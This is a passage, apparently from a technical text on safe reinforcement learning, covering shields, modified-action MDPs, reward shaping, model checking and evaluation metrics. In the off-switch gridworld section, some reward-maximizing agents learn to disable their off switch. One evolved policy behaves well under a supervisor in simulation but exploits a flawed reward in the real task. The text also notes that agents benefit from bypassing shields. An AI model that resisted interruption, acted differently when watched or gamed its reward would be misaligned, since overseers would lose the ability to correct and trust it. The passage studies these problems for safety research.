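An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the environment executes whatever action the policy selects. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one component, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the environment executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. For a shield that removes forbidden actions and rescales the rest, it is

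$$
P_A(a \mid \pi, s) =
\begin{cases}
\pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is permitted in } s\\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $Z$ is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. The same component can describe a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

Several training methods lead to the same optimal policy in an ordinary process but to different ones when something overrides the agent. Langlois and Everitt's versions of Q-learning and Sarsa all credit the executed action. They differ in how they value the next state $s'$:

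| Algorithm | Value of the next state |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q-value of any action in $s'$ |
| Virtual Sarsa | The Q-value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy in $s'$ |
| Empirical Sarsa | The Q-value of the action executed in $s'$ |

Suppose the agent is one step away from the state in the example and can either step into it or take a detour worth 50. Q-learning values the state at 62 because "right" has the highest entry, even though the shield will veto that action. Stepping into the state therefore seems worth −1 + 0.9 × 62 = 54.8, and the agent walks up to a gap it can't use. Empirical Sarsa uses the entry for "down", which is 53. The step is then worth only 46.7, so the agent takes the detour.

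The Q-learning update doesn't depend on overrides. An executed action has the same result whether the agent or the shield chose it, and the update uses the highest Q-value in the next state even if the shield would block the corresponding action. The Q-values therefore converge to those of an environment without overrides, and the agent learns the best policy for that environment. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same policy if its exploration fades over time.

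Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not the current one. It learns to avoid states where an override would reduce its reward, but in such a state it still proposes the action with the highest Q-value. It may also have no policy to converge to. In an example by Langlois and Everitt, the override applies only if the policy always chooses one particular action, and no policy satisfies the algorithm's equations.

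Methods that directly maximize reward adapt fully to overrides. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variations of a policy and favor those that collect the most reward. This reward already reflects every override, so the search can favor policies that avoid overrides in any way that increases reward, including by changing what they propose. In a test where a supervisor checked the agent in an imperfect simulation, this method produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited a flawed reward in the real task.

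Orseau and Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one do not affect what Q-learning learns. They found that these interruptions do affect what Sarsa learns, but not what a modified version, Safe Sarsa, learns. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to overrides that depend on the agent's policy.

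### Why a strict veto breaks the guarantee

The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the environment to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a strict veto prevents. Epsilon-greedy exploration normally meets this requirement, but under a shield it only guarantees that the agent keeps *proposing* every action.

In the example, "right" keeps its value of 62 even if the adversary almost always steps into the gap, which would make its true value close to −100. An agent under a strict veto therefore may not learn the policy that would be best without overrides. Its behavior without the shield depends partly on the values its table happened to contain for the vetoed actions. A supervisor who let "right" through 1% of the time would satisfy the condition, but only by allowing some collisions.

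Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, looks for restrictions that still let the agent try every action in every state. A rule that always forbids the same action in the same state does not allow this, but a rule that depends on how the agent reached the state may. Suppose a robot with a faulty motor on a 4 by 4 board may not move right twice in a row. It can still try moving right from a given cell by entering that cell from below. But if the robot may move right only after moving up twice, it can never move right from the two bottom rows, because no cell there has two cells below it.

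For deterministic, fully known environments, Chen gives an exact test of whether a rule lets the agent try everything. The test helps with rules about sequences of moves but doesn't help much with a veto on collisions, because a move into the adversary's path is just as dangerous however the agent reached the cell.

### The off switch and the whisky

Whether an agent should ignore overrides depends on what causes them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment where it should. A robot crosses a warehouse through a narrow corridor, where a supervisor stops it half the time so that it doesn't run into workers. Once stopped, the robot stays where it is until the episode ends. The robot can avoid being stopped by taking a longer route over a button that disables the off switch.

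The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route over the button takes 14. The direct route earns either 40 or −100 points with equal probability, for an average of −30. The longer route always earns 36, so a robot that maximizes reward presses the button to disable its off switch. Leike and colleagues want the robot to be *safely interruptible*, Orseau and Armstrong's term for an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

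On another board, the agent should take overrides into account. A bottle of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace many of the agent's own, which makes the goal harder to reach.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on both boards for 100 million steps, with 15 training runs each. They shrank the whisky board to make learning easier. Purely random moves do little harm on a small board, so they also made its random moves lead away from the goal more often.

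| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The right answer is "no" in both columns, and every algorithm got exactly one column right. The supervisor and the whisky both replace the agent's chosen action with another, so each algorithm treats them the same way, either ignoring both or planning around both. The result for virtual Sarsa on the off-switch board is less certain than the others because individual runs switched back and forth between the two routes.

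A designer can get the intended behavior on both boards by recording the two kinds of override differently. If the designer records the executed action when the supervisor intervenes, a Q-learning agent ignores the supervisor. If the designer records the proposed action when the agent is drunk, drunkenness becomes part of how the environment responds, and the agent learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the override depends on the action the agent selects, and not on other features of its policy.

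The same choice applies to a safety veto. An agent that ignores the shield has no incentive to disable it, but may keep approaching gaps that the shield blocks. An agent that takes the shield into account plans better routes, but would also benefit from bypassing it. Even an agent that ignores overrides can learn some kinds of evasion. If a shield wrongly permits a dangerous action that earns points, as happened in Road Runner under human oversight, Q-learning learns the value of that action like any other.

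### When all unsafe proposals look the same

Assigning each proposed action the reward that followed it causes another problem when actions are continuous. In the steering example from the section on replacement actions, the shield reduces any right turn of more than 12 degrees to 12. Proposals of 13, 20 and 30 degrees all have the same result, so the agent can't tell that 13 is nearly safe and 30 is not. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

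It matters most for *actor-critic* algorithms, in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. The actor improves by shifting its choice in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If every turn beyond 12 degrees has the same value, there is no such direction, and the actor can get stuck on an unsafe proposal even when the best action is a gentle turn well inside the safe range.

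The usual solution is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$h = w\,\lVert u - u^{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the proposed action, $u^{\text{safe}}$ is the executed action, and $w$ is a weight. With $w = 0.01$, the three proposals lose 0.01, 0.64 and 3.24 points, so training pushes the actor to turn less sharply.

Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four control tasks. With A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, the penalty clearly improved the return on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly improved it on managing a building's energy use. It slightly reduced the return on a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. The penalty weight also needs to be chosen carefully, since a large one could seriously reduce the return on the pendulum task.

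*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that aliasing can stop learning altogether, and that a penalty of this kind restores a direction for updating the actor.

Sources disagree about which action the critic should learn from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action, because the critic would otherwise assign outcomes to actions that never took place. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the actor still looks for the proposal with the highest estimated value, it will rely on the critic's estimates for unsafe actions, on which the critic has no data. The gridworld agent that credits only executed actions has the same problem, because its untested value of 62 for "right" is higher than its tested value for "down". Learning from executed actions is safer if the agent also chooses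 only among actions that have been executed before.

### Removing the veto after training

A designer may want to remove the shield after training because it takes too long to compute or needs information that the agent won't have once deployed. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says that the designer can discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, though keeping it is useful if that policy has no safety guarantee.

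On a small board, the designer can list the action the shielded agent executes in each state and have the agent follow that list. The list contains only safe actions, so the agent no longer needs the shield as long as the adversary does nothing the shield's model left out. A robot's policy, however, is usually a neural network that has to generalize to situations it hasn't seen, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that it often fails to do so safely.

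In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. During training, they used a filter, a penalty for unsafe proposals, both or neither. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
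| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A robot trained with the filter alone did worse once the filter was removed than a robot that had never had one, probably because the robot without a filter collided during training and learned from it. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, but it prevented collisions while the robot was learning. The combined method also worked on a real humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

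A penalty alone doesn't always work. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal past a single obstacle. When the robot was penalised for deviating from the filter's action but the filter never overrode it, it learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The result may differ from that of *CBF-RL* because the robot there earned points for any progress towards the goal, while this one earned points only on arrival. The penalty may have outweighed such a rare reward.

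The wheeled robot learned to reach the goal while a filter overrode its actions. When Guerrier and colleagues turned the filter off, the robot drove straight through the obstacle. Its critic had assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot was facing the goal.

The method that worked was to fade the filter out during training. The robot executed a weighted average of the filter's action and its own, and the filter's weight fell to zero by the end. The robot first learned to reach the goal and then, as the protection weakened, to avoid the obstacle. By the end, it earned the maximum reward without a filter. Carr and colleagues found a similar result in partially observable gridworlds, with far fewer violations when the shield disappeared gradually than all at once. The drawback of fading is that the robot has to learn about the danger while the filter no longer fully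 protects it.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) train a team of robots to cross each other's paths among obstacles, without any collisions during training. A central filter protects the whole team while it learns, but the filter needs every robot's position and proposed action. For 20 robots it takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, while the learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds on each robot.

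Their method has two parts. The first is implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions and never uses the critic to evaluate any others. This deals with overvalued unsafe proposals, but the training data still contain hardly any examples of how to get out of a near-collision, because the filter keeps the robots from getting into one.

The second part fills this gap by copying the filter. The software makes up situations in which robots are close to an obstacle or to each other, runs the filter on them, and trains the policy to imitate the filter's outputs. No robot has to enter these situations, so training remains free of collisions.

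The table shows how robots trained in teams of three performed without the filter. Each cell gives the share of episodes with a collision, followed by the share of robots that reached their goals. SAC is a widely used actor-critic algorithm.

| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with the filter | 98.3% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.9% |
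| Copying the filter only | 0% / 93.2% | 2.0% / 92.6% |
| Executed actions and copying | 0% / 93.4% | 7.0% / 99.6% |

Learning from executed actions removed most collisions in the team of three but none in the larger team, where near-collisions are common. Copying the filter reduced collisions the most. In the team of three, it also lowered the share of robots reaching their goals by about 6 percentage points, because the robots sometimes waited at narrow gaps. Most of this loss comes from the filter being conservative, since only 95% of robots reached their goals with the filter on.

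Gadipudi and colleagues also ran the *CBF-RL* method on the three-robot task. It led to collisions in 44% of episodes, and only 11% of robots reached their goals. They explain that its penalty discourages robots from approaching any obstacle or teammate, and that every route through a crowded crossing passes close to one.

They prove a limit on how far an imperfect copy can stray. Let $h$ be the distance left before a robot enters the safety buffer around an obstacle. The filter lets $h$ shrink at a rate of at most $\alpha h$. If the robot controls its velocity directly, starts outside the buffer and never exceeds this rate by more than $\bar{\nu}$, then at all times

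$$h \ge -\bar{\nu}/\alpha$$

With $\alpha$ = 2 per second and an excess of at most 0.1 meters per second, the robot enters the buffer by no more than 5 centimeters, however long it runs. The robot therefore never collides if the buffer is 10 centimeters wide.

The training loss measures the average error over the made-up situations, not the maximum over all situations. Gadipudi and colleagues turn this average into a limit on the probability of a collision by assuming that the robots won't encounter any kind of situation much more often than it appeared in training. This assumption is reasonable for teammates that are all trying to avoid each other, but a learning adversary would steer the robot towards the situations in which its copy of the filter is worst.

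## Testing caution against task success

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues tested second-best selection against an adversary that learned at the same time as the agent. The veto prevented nearly all collisions, but the agent almost never reached its goal. They also tried two forms of *reward shaping*, which gives an agent extra rewards to guide its learning. With one form, the agent collided in about 5% of episodes but apparently reached the goal in most of the others.

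### The board and the adversaries

The agent starts in the upper left corner of the 6 by 6 board, and the goal is in the lower right corner, ten moves away. The rewards are those from the first section (100 for the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step), and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agents trained for 2,000 episodes using Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration, and the paper describes its results as averages over 50 runs.

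The three-cell patrol covers the only two cells next to the goal. The five-cell patrol covers the same three cells and two more, so it spends less of its time next to the goal. The learning adversary starts in the same corner as the agent.

The table shows the collision rate at the end of training, before the researchers added any defense.

| Adversary | Agent sees nothing around it | Agent sees neighboring cells |
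|---|---|---|
| Five-cell patrol | 20% | 0% |
| Three-cell patrol | 40% | 7% |
| Learning adversary | 86% | 41% |

The paper gives the 86% in its text and the 41% in a table, without explaining the difference. The text refers to a test in which neither side could see the other, but according to the table's caption, the agent had observations. The patrol figures differ in the same way, so the difference is probably due to whether the agent could see the other side.

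An agent that can see also keeps a second table of Q-values, in which a move onto a visible adversary's cell earns −100, so even the "undefended" agent in the comparison below had some protection.

### How reward shaping works

Extra rewards can easily teach the wrong behavior. Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* cites an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for riding a simulated bicycle towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Something similar would happen on the 6 by 6 board if each step towards the goal earned 5 extra points. A step forward would earn 4 points in total and a step back would lose 1, so the agent would do best to keep repeating the pair for 3 points each time and enter the goal just before time ran out.

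Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which is a rough guess at how good the state is. Each step then earns an extra reward equal to the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is minus the number of moves left to the goal. The agent gains 1 extra point for each step toward the goal and loses 1 for each step away. If it starts 10 moves from the goal, the potential rises from −10 to 0 by the time it arrives, so every route to the goal earns 10 extra points, however many detours it includes. The shaping therefore doesn't change which route is best.

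This works only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the requirement includes the state where a time limit cuts the episode off. Otherwise, an agent that collided one cell from the goal would keep 9 of the 10 extra points, while an agent that timed out in its starting corner would get none.

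Potential-based shaping affects how quickly an agent learns but not how cautious it should be. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent without shaping rewards makes the same updates as one with them if its initial Q-values equal the potential. If the best policy accepts some risk of a collision, it is still the best policy after shaping. A veto, by contrast, changes which actions the agent can take.

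Even a perfect potential may not speed up learning. On a 25 by 25 board, Müller and Kudenko set the potential to the true value of each state. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 converged quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues tried two potentials. One uses the agent's distance to the goal. The other multiplies the reward at a location by the share of past moves there that did not end in a collision.

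### Counting successes, collisions and timeouts

The table compares the defenses against the learning adversary. The agent could see its neighboring cells in every case, and the adversary could not.

| Defense | Final collision rate | Agent's total reward | Adversary's total reward | Model-checked chance of reaching the goal in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | −208,903 | 76,557 | 0 |
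| Second-best selection | 0.00 | −200,477 | 142 | 0 |
| Shaping by distance | 0.05 | 45,240 | 10,050 | 0.1 |
| Shaping by collision history | 0.30 | −126,488 | 63,330 | 0 |

The paper doesn't report how often the agents reached the goal, but readers can mostly infer it from the point totals. The shortest route takes nine ordinary steps and a final one, so a success earns at most 91 points. The slowest success earns 1 point. An agent loses about 100 points for a timeout and between 100 and 199 for a collision, depending on when it happens. The adversary gets 100 points per collision, so its total shows how many collisions there were.

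With second-best selection, the adversary's 142 points correspond to an average of 1.4 collisions in 2,000 episodes. The agent averaged −100.2 points per episode, so nearly every episode must have timed out. Its total is slightly below the −200,000 it would have received if all 2,000 had timed out, perhaps because some timeouts deducted 101 points. Even if so, the agent can't have reached the goal in more than about 16 episodes. An agent that stayed in its starting corner throughout training by pushing against the wall would have scored about the same, provided the adversary didn't collide with it.

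The undefended agent collided in about 766 episodes. If the other 1,234 all timed out, they account for about −123,400 points. The remaining −85,500 points average −112 per collision, which is consistent with collisions after about 12 steps. In the last episode of training, the agent's reward averaged −101.5 across runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.86, which would have been much larger if even one run had succeeded. The undefended agent therefore hardly ever reached the goal either, and the veto only turned its collisions into timeouts.

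Without an adversary, an agent moving at random would reach the goal within 100 steps in roughly 40% of episodes, so the size of the board doesn't explain these failures.

Shaping by distance did far better. If all 2,000 episodes had ended in failures scoring −100 points each, the total would have been −200,000. Replacing one such failure with the fastest possible success adds 191 points. A total of 45,240 therefore requires at least 245,240 / 191 = 1,284 successes, or 64% of all episodes. The same calculation gives at least 19% for shaping by collision history.

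These two estimates assume that the totals exclude the extra rewards, but the paper doesn't specify whether they do. If the totals included those rewards, an agent could score well without succeeding. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of −10 in the starting corner, an agent that waits there earns −9 + 10 = 1 extra point per step, which cancels the step cost.

If the estimates are right, an agent on this board could reach the goal most of the time, and the undefended agent's main problem was that it had not learned how. Unlike the veto, shaping addressed that problem. A direct route leaves the adversary less time to catch the agent, which may be why shaping by distance also reduced collisions.

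The near-zero collision rate under second-best selection is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The adversary learned only from collisions and experienced just one or two in 2,000 episodes, so the veto was never tested against an adversary that had learned to catch this agent.

### Errors and gaps in the reported results

Some of the averages probably come from far fewer than 50 runs. Against the undefended agent, the adversary's average reward in the last episode was 28.57, with a standard deviation of 48.79. The adversary earns either 0 or 100 points per episode, so an average over 50 runs would be an even number. Both figures exactly match two collisions in seven runs. For an adversary that could see its surroundings, the average of 25.00 and standard deviation of 46.30 match two collisions in eight runs.

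The paper reports a standard deviation of 666.67 for the adversary's reward with shaping by collision history, which is impossible because that reward is always 0 or 100.

The printed formula for the distance potential has the wrong sign. It uses the distance itself, so each step towards the goal would lose a point and each step away would gain one. Klassen's gridworld example uses minus the distance, divided by 0.8 because moves there succeed only 80% of the time. The shaped agent did well, so the sign is probably a misprint.

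The potential based on collision history has a similar flaw. The reward in an ordinary cell is −1, so a cell where no move has ended in a collision gets a potential of −1. A more dangerous cell, where half of the moves have ended in a collision, gets a higher potential of −0.5. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues instead attribute the poor result to the adversary moving at every step, which makes past collisions in a cell a poor guide to the next one.

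This potential also changes during training, which complicates the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the guarantee then requires each step to use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. The state must also include whatever the potential depends on, here the collision record. When several agents learn at once, the guarantee covers the game's equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, rather than a single best policy.

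### Model checking a trained policy

*Model checking* computes the probability of an outcome from a model instead of estimating it from test episodes. If the agent and the adversary both follow fixed policies, every state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The result is a *Markov chain*, which is a Markov decision process with no choices left. Let $x(s)$ be the probability of reaching the goal from state $s$ without a collision. It is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision, and in every other state

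$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,x(s')$$

Software called a model checker solves these equations for all states together. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues used the model checker PRISM. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) provides a tutorial on another model checker, Storm.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses a tool called COOL-MC to connect a trained policy to the model checker Storm. From the starting state, the tool builds a Markov chain by looking up the policy's action in each state the agent can reach and adding only the states that action can lead to, which keeps the chain small.

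One of Gross's experiments shows why the whole policy needs checking. A language model wrote the weights of a small neural network policy, then corrected them using a list of optimal actions. The corrected policy matched 98.4% of the listed actions but violated its safety requirement. The language model fixed the problem after one round of feedback from the model checker.

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues computed the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps and the probability of ever reaching it. These were 10% and 100% for the agent that used shaping by distance, and both were zero for the other three agents. A gap between 10% and 100% is possible in principle, because an agent with a 0.1% chance of getting through at each step will eventually succeed but has only about a 10% chance of doing so within 100 steps.

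The checked model has 36 states, one for each position of the agent. It leaves out the adversary and therefore collisions, so even a 100% chance of reaching the goal doesn't rule out a collision on the way. The model also can't represent how the agent's choice of move depends on whether the adversary is next to it. A model with the positions of both the agent and the adversary would have 36 × 36 = 1,296 states, which is still very small for a model checker.

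The computed probabilities also conflict with the training results. In the last episode, the agent with distance shaping earned an average of 29 points. If this figure excludes the extra rewards, at least two thirds of the runs must have reached the goal, but the computed probability is only 10%. The agent with collision-history shaping apparently reached the goal in at least 19% of training episodes, but its computed probability of ever doing so is zero. The paper does not explain either discrepancy, so its model checking provides no reliable guarantee about the trained agents.

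A more useful check would include the adversary's position and compute the probability that the agent reaches the goal within 100 steps without a collision. The designer can also leave the adversary's moves unspecified and have the software find the lowest probability any adversary could cause. On a small board, this gives the worst case without training an adversary.

### What to measure

Because total reward can hide timeouts, a test should report four figures separately:

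| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of episodes with a collision |
| Task success rate | Share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal in time and without a collision |
| Timeout rate | Share of episodes that run out of time without a collision |
| Veto frequency | Share of steps on which the shield overrides the agent |

The first three add up to 100%, which makes mistakes easy to spot. Success needs its own figure because a shield can raise the score without producing any wins, as it did on the largest maze in the Pac-Man results described earlier.

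Some tests let an episode continue after a collision, so the success rate has to exclude episodes with collisions. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot task in which the success rate stays close to 100% even if the robot hits a pillar in 80% of episodes. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written directions, calls a success with at least one collision a "dirty success" and reports the share of successes that are dirty.

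A success rate that counts only collision-free runs doesn't show why a cautious agent fails. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that robots may wander instead of advancing if the penalty for harm is large. *RT-Safe* (2026) records how often an agent waits and how often it succeeds without a collision. It also weights each success by route length, so an agent that takes 20 moves when 10 would do gets half credit.

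Veto frequency helps explain a low success rate. If the shield rarely intervenes, the agent may have learned to stay away from the goal, whereas constant intervention probably means the agent is still trying to reach the goal but the shield keeps blocking it. Krasowski and colleagues reported veto frequency in the benchmark described earlier, where shields with perfect safety records differed widely in how often they intervened.

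### Baselines and a fresh adversary

Comparing the guarded agent with an unguarded one shows how much harm the veto prevents. The unguarded agent should have the same observations but no built-in avoidance. If it had its own avoidance, the test would measure only what the veto adds to that defense.

Comparing a trained agent with one that never moves shows how much of its safety comes from doing nothing. On the 6 by 6 board, this comparison would have exposed the problem, because second-best selection achieved almost the same total reward as a motionless agent. It is also useful to compare against an agent that moves at random, since a trained agent that reaches the goal less often than that has clearly failed to learn the task.

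The adversary needs a fair chance to find the agent's weaknesses. After training, the designer can freeze the agent and train a new adversary against it until the collision rate stops rising. Littman trained challengers this way in his soccer experiments. The adversary shouldn't have to discover its first collision by luck, so the designer could start some episodes with the players close together, or begin with an adversary that has already learned to catch an unguarded agent.

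A second adversary should earn points whenever the agent fails to reach its goal. The adversary on the 6 by 6 board gained nothing from a timeout, so it had no reason to block the agent's path. Blocking a cautious agent may be much easier than catching it. In the earlier example with two rows of cells, the adversary could hold the agent between two cells until time ran out just by following it.

If an agent has no collisions in 100 test episodes, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 3% (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a collision. Agents trained the same way can also behave differently, so the test should include several independently trained agents, and the results should show how much they differ.

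### Varying the strictness

Measuring how much caution reduces task success requires testing the shield at more than one setting. Suppose an agent has two routes to its goal. The short route has one step with a 4% risk of collision, and the long route has one step with a 1% risk. The agent can also wait safely where it is. It takes the short route whenever the shield allows it.

| Highest risk the shield permits | Route taken | Collisions | Successes | Timeouts |
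|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Short | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| 2% | Long | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Tightening the limit from 5% to 2% reduces harm and increases success. Tightening it further eliminates the last 1% of collisions, but the agent then never completes the task. Testing only the first two settings would therefore miss that caution can reduce success, while testing only the strictest would make the task look impossible.

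The designer should therefore test many settings and plot the collision rate against the success rate. Each setting needs its own training run, because an agent trained under a loose shield may not have learned the routes that a strict one still allows. If the success rate drops abruptly, the designer should test more settings near the drop.

Model checking can compute the highest success rate that any agent could achieve under each setting, which can be plotted as an upper limit. If the agent falls far short of this limit, it needs better training. If the limit is close to zero, as when the agent must fetch an item from the dead end, more training won't help and the designer has to change the rule or the task.

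The best setting may also vary within an episode. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *DiffCVaR* that a fixed, cautious limit can make a robot too timid in a dense crowd or leave it with no permitted action, while a loose one lets it make more progress but less safely. Their robot learns to adjust its risk level and safety margin as it moves. A test of such a robot should still include fixed settings, to show whether the adjustment improves on the best of them.

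### A toolchain for shielded gridworlds

Pranger and Könighofer provide two tools that make many of these tests easier to run. *MiniGridSafe* extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of gridworlds, with features for safety research. *TempestPy* computes shields and connects them to standard Python software for reinforcement learning. Before this, users had to write the connecting code themselves and usually also describe the environment in a formal modeling language.

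MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles, which can push the agent sideways, and "sticky" actions, which the agent may repeat by accident. It also adds other characters, whose behavior the designer writes as a list of tasks, such as going to a cell, moving at random for a while or following the agent. The tasks don't include learning, so a test against a learning adversary would require extra work.

To set up a shielded training run, the software first translates the board into a PRISM model, which the designer can read and check. Any other characters in the model are opponents that may act in the most harmful way possible. TempestPy then computes the risk of each action in each state. Finally, a wrapper around the environment applies the veto during training, as either a pre-shield or a post-shield. A post-shield replaces a vetoed action with a fixed action, the safest action or the safe action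 with the highest Q-value, and the designer chooses which.

As with the delta-shield, the designer can try many degrees of strictness without computing the risks again.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a board where the agent had to pass a lava pit on slippery tiles. Each agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

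In their other test, described earlier, an absolute veto helped an agent get past a patrolling adversary. The agents lost 0.01 points per step and 1 point for being caught, so dodging for 100 steps lost them as many points as being caught. The shielded agent's high reward is still good evidence that it reached the goal, because nothing else earned points.

The results of both tests are averages over five training runs and include rewards and safety violations, but not timeouts or veto frequency. Two thresholds on one board are also too few to show where caution begins to reduce success. The patrol received no reward for catching or blocking the agent, so the tests don't show whether the shielded agent would still reach its goal against an opponent that had learned to stop it.
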